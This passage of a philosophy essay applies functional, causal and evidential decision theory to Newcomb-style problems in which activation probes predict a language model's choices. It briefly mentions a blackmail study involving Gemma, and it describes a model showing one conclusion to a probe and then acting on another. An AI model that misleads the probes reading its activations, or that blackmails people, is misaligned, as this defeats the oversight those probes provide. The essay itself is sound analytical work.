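FDT recommends smoking in the lesion problem. A lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so the agent assumes the same chance of cancer whether it smokes or not. To support distinguishing lesions from predictors, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a CDT agent that is offered two binding contracts in advance, one to take a single box and the other never to smoke. It will sign the first if the predictor has not yet examined the agent, because signing makes a full box more likely. It will refuse the second, because abstaining does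 nothing to prevent cancer. Even a CDT agent therefore treats a predictor differently from a lesion when it can plan ahead.

It is hard to say what would follow if the function gave a different output. A function that outputs "one box" for a given input does so necessarily, and imagining otherwise is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 has another answer. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such reasoning.

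### Whether anything settles which algorithm is running

William MacAskill (2019) thinks this gap leaves FDT without clear recommendations. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. That predictor doesn't run anything like the chooser's algorithm, so FDT would seem to recommend taking both boxes. Neal gives the same answer for statistical predictors, but it is awkward for FDT because FDT's supporters appeal to the intuition that one-boxing is right, and MacAskill doubts that this intuition ever depended on how the predictor worked.

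MacAskill then imagines a physical process that influences both the choice and the contents of the box. The process starts out as simple as a lesion and gradually becomes more like an agent making a forecast. At some step FDT must switch from recommending both boxes to recommending one, and it seems implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much.

The deepest objection is that physical facts alone don't determine which algorithm a process is running. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one doesn't, and omits it wherever the ordinary one shows it. The two compute different functions if the sign has its usual meaning on both, but the same function if the foreign calculator uses it to mark positive numbers. MacAskill argues that we can choose between these descriptions only by interpreting the symbols, so whether a predictor is running the chooser's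 algorithm also depends on interpretation.

Abram Demski, who works on such theories and commented on MacAskill's draft, replies to each point. He accepts that an agent might reasonably take both boxes against a very crude predictor. The sharp switch doesn't trouble him, because every theory that compares expected values recommends a different act once a small change makes that act's expected value the highest. CDT, for example, switches when an agent becomes slightly more confident in one causal story than another. This reply works if the dependence between predictor and agent comes in degrees, but not if two processes either share an algorithm or don't, which is the version MacAskill attacks.

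On the deepest objection, Demski concedes that FDT's supporters do not yet know how to define the hypotheticals it needs. But he thinks that other people need facts about computation too, such as anyone who believes that a mind is conscious because of what it computes. This includes Neal, whose argument for taking one box when the predictor runs a simulation assumes that the simulation is conscious because it works as the person does. If no fact settles what a process computes, the objection counts against Neal's answer as much as FDT's.

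Demski also argues that the competing theories face a similar problem. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of such problems, Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent certain of its own choice cannot calculate the probabilities EDT requires, because the probability of an outcome given an act it is certain not to take is 0/0. They also consider two robots with the same code and experiences, and write that whether one robot controls both robots' actions or only its own depends on where it draws the boundary around itself.

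Other defences avoid the objection. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 post, derives one-boxing from the assumption that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure, but MacAskill is asking what would make that assumption true.

Language models make part of this dispute more concrete. An exact replay produces the same bits as the original at every step, so checking that the two runs match does not require interpreting any symbols. Models that only resemble each other are harder to compare. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critical post from June 2026, asks whether a change in the algorithm of Claude Opus 4.6 would also change that of Claude Opus 4.7, and FDT's supporters have no agreed way to answer.

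MacAskill's other main objection applies even when the predictor clearly runs a simulation. An agent must choose between two open boxes. The left one holds a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right one is safe but costs $100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases has written a note explaining that it put the bomb on the left because it expected the agent to go right. Under FDT, the agent should go left, because an agent whose function outputs "left" almost never finds a bomb there. Demski compares the objection to the complaint of a gambler who took excellent odds and lost. But unlike the gambler, the agent sees the bomb before it has to choose, and most people would pay the $100.

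One commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that the right choice depends on what the simulated agent saw. If the simulation saw no bomb, an agent that sees one knows it is real and should go right. If the simulation also saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated, and going left might save the real agent $100. This is the same uncertainty Neal describes, and the right choice again depends on how much the agent cares about its other version.

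### A probe that reads only the prompt

None of these writers discusses probes, so applying their arguments to probes is an inference. A copy that stops at the end of the prompt never writes any reasoning, so a model that finds its own reasoning in its context can rule out being in that copy. Its probability c is then zero, which removes Neal's reason for taking one box. Only a pattern learned from past runs remains, as with the Norwegians and Italians, so on Neal's view the model should take both boxes. Under EDT it should still take one box if the probe is accurate enough and the model does not know the forecast.

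*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* assumes that any reliable predictor is almost certainly a simulator. The moderately accurate probes in the tool-call study are a counterexample, because they were usually right without simulating any of the reasoning.

The model also has to be sure which method the predictor used. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor used a full run instead of the probe. Given a full run, the model is equally likely to be the copy or the original, so c, its overall chance of being the copy, is 0.5%. Under CDT, taking one box is then worth about $4,000 more on average than taking both. CDT recommends both boxes only if the chance of a full run is below about 0.2%, and few agents could be that certain about what an operator does on its own servers.

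A model might also be in one of the runs that produce the probe's training data. Those runs do contain reasoning, and their outcomes help determine what the probe later predicts. Suppose there are 1,000 training games and 400 real ones, and the model can't tell them apart. Under CDT, taking one box is better if a single extra one-boxing choice in training raises the average share of full boxes in the real games by more than one in a million. One example in 1,000 could easily have a larger effect than that. Neal's two cases are therefore harder to separate for a language model than for a person, because the statistics come from other runs of the same model.

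FDT gives no clear answer about such a probe. The partial run performs the first part of the agent's own computation, which makes it look like a predictor, but the probe then applies a weighted sum that is nothing like the reasoning it replaces. Steering experiments might help decide whether the probe is more like a predictor or a symptom. If the probe's direction also controls the choice, as in Gemma's choices between tasks, the probe is reading a step in the decision. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the direction predicted choices without controlling them, so it looks more like a symptom. Neither result shows what would have been different at the end of the prompt if the decision function had given another output.

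### A reading taken during the reasoning

Later readings raise a different problem. Neal requires participants to have ample time to think after the predictor fills the boxes, because earlier thinking could influence the prediction. The philosopher Peter Slezak suggested predicting choices from brain activity that appears 350 to 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding. Neal calls it ridiculous to allow less than half a second between prediction and choice.

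A probe that reads a model at the end of its reasoning has the same fault. By then the model has finished deliberating and only has to write its answer. While the model reasons, the predictor has not yet filled the box, and the reasoning helps determine the activations the probe will read. The model therefore has an ordinary causal reason to settle on taking one box.

The probe in the blackmail study, which had an AUROC of about 0.74 just before Gemma acted, shows how strong that reason could be. Suppose that the probe's scores for the two choices follow bell curves of equal width, with means d standard deviations apart. Then

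AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

balanced accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, and balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two choices. An AUROC of 0.74 gives d ≈ 0.91 and a balanced accuracy of about 67.5%. With the threshold halfway between the two means, the probe is equally accurate for both choices.

If a probe for box choices were this good, EDT would value taking one box at $675,000 and taking both at about $326,000. The accuracy is far above the 0.5005 threshold, and EDT would still recommend one box until the small prize reached about 35% of the large one. CDT would also recommend one box while the model is still reasoning. If concluding "one box" instead of "both" raises the chance of a full box from 32.5% to 67.5%, that effect is worth $350,000, and the model gives up only $1,000 to get it. A probe can therefore be accurate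 enough for Newcomb's problem but read the activations too late for EDT and CDT to disagree.

The model's one remaining chance to gain the extra $1,000 is to conclude that it will take one box, let the probe read that conclusion, and then write "both". But if agents in the training data often did this, the probe could learn to recognise them.

If the model knows that the probe reads its activations part-way through its deliberation, say at token 375 of 1,500, CDT gives it a reason to favour one box up to that point and both boxes afterwards. The setup is a proper Newcomb problem only if most of the reasoning comes after the probe's reading.

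### When the chooser knows what the probe reads

The usual way to reconcile EDT with smoking in the lesion problem is the "tickle defence". If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, a person who notices the desire already has evidence of the lesion. Smoking provides no further evidence, so EDT also recommends smoking. The same reasoning could lead EDT to reject one-boxing. If a model already knows the activations the probe reads, its choice is no longer evidence of the prediction, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

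This applies especially to a probe that reads only the prompt. Such a probe can detect the model's tendency on that prompt but none of the chance events that follow, so a model that knows its tendency exactly learns nothing more about the forecast by choosing. Neal makes the same point about people who choose at random. If the predictor always forecasts a person's likelier choice, someone who has settled on taking one box with probability 0.8 can work out that that box is full, and then has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

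Near-certain self-knowledge is necessary, however. Suppose a model takes one box 80% of the time on some prompts and 20% of the time on the others, and the probe always forecasts the more common choice. The model thinks that this prompt is probably one on which it usually takes one box:

| How sure the model is | Chance of a full box if it takes one | Chance of a full box if it takes both | Expected gain from taking one |
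|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20% | $599,000 |
| 90% | 97.3% | 69.2% | $280,000 |
| 99% | 99.75% | 96.12% | $35,300 |
| 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.60% | $2,700 |
| 99.99% | 99.997% | 99.960% | −$600 |

EDT recommends taking both boxes only when the model is more than about 99.97% sure. Current models probably know far less about themselves than that, since GPT-4o predicted its own answers poorly even after special training. The correlation should therefore remain despite ordinary self-knowledge, but it would disappear if someone told the model its rate on that exact prompt, or gave it the probe and its own weights.

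Ahmed argues that the tickle defence fails when a common cause works through deliberation. Someone who knows all their initial desires and inclinations may still be unable to tell what they will conclude until they finish reasoning. This applies to language models when a probe reads the activations partway through the reasoning. By then, two runs on the same prompt may have begun different lines of argument, and the model may be unable to predict its own conclusion even though the activations already contain signs of it.

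The cause might also be the agent's decision theory. Ellery Eells dismissed this possibility because he thought rational people would all use the correct theory. Neal answers that the long debate over Newcomb's problem shows how often careful people get decision theory wrong. Language models are a clearer example, because training Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas made it much more likely to endorse CDT. A probe could detect such a leaning, but a model that examined only its desire for money would miss it.

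Under FDT, knowing the forecast need not change the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend taking one box even when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the $1 million, because agents who would take both in that position almost always find the million-dollar box empty. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review, replies that an agent who sees two full boxes is guaranteed $1,000 more by taking both. On that view, one-boxers end up richer only because the situation rewards an irrational choice.

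An operator who wants the choice to remain evidence of the prediction has to hide the reading from the agent until it has acted. Aaronson describes a way to do this and still prove afterwards that the forecast came first. The predictor sends the chooser an encrypted forecast at the start and releases the key once the choice is final.
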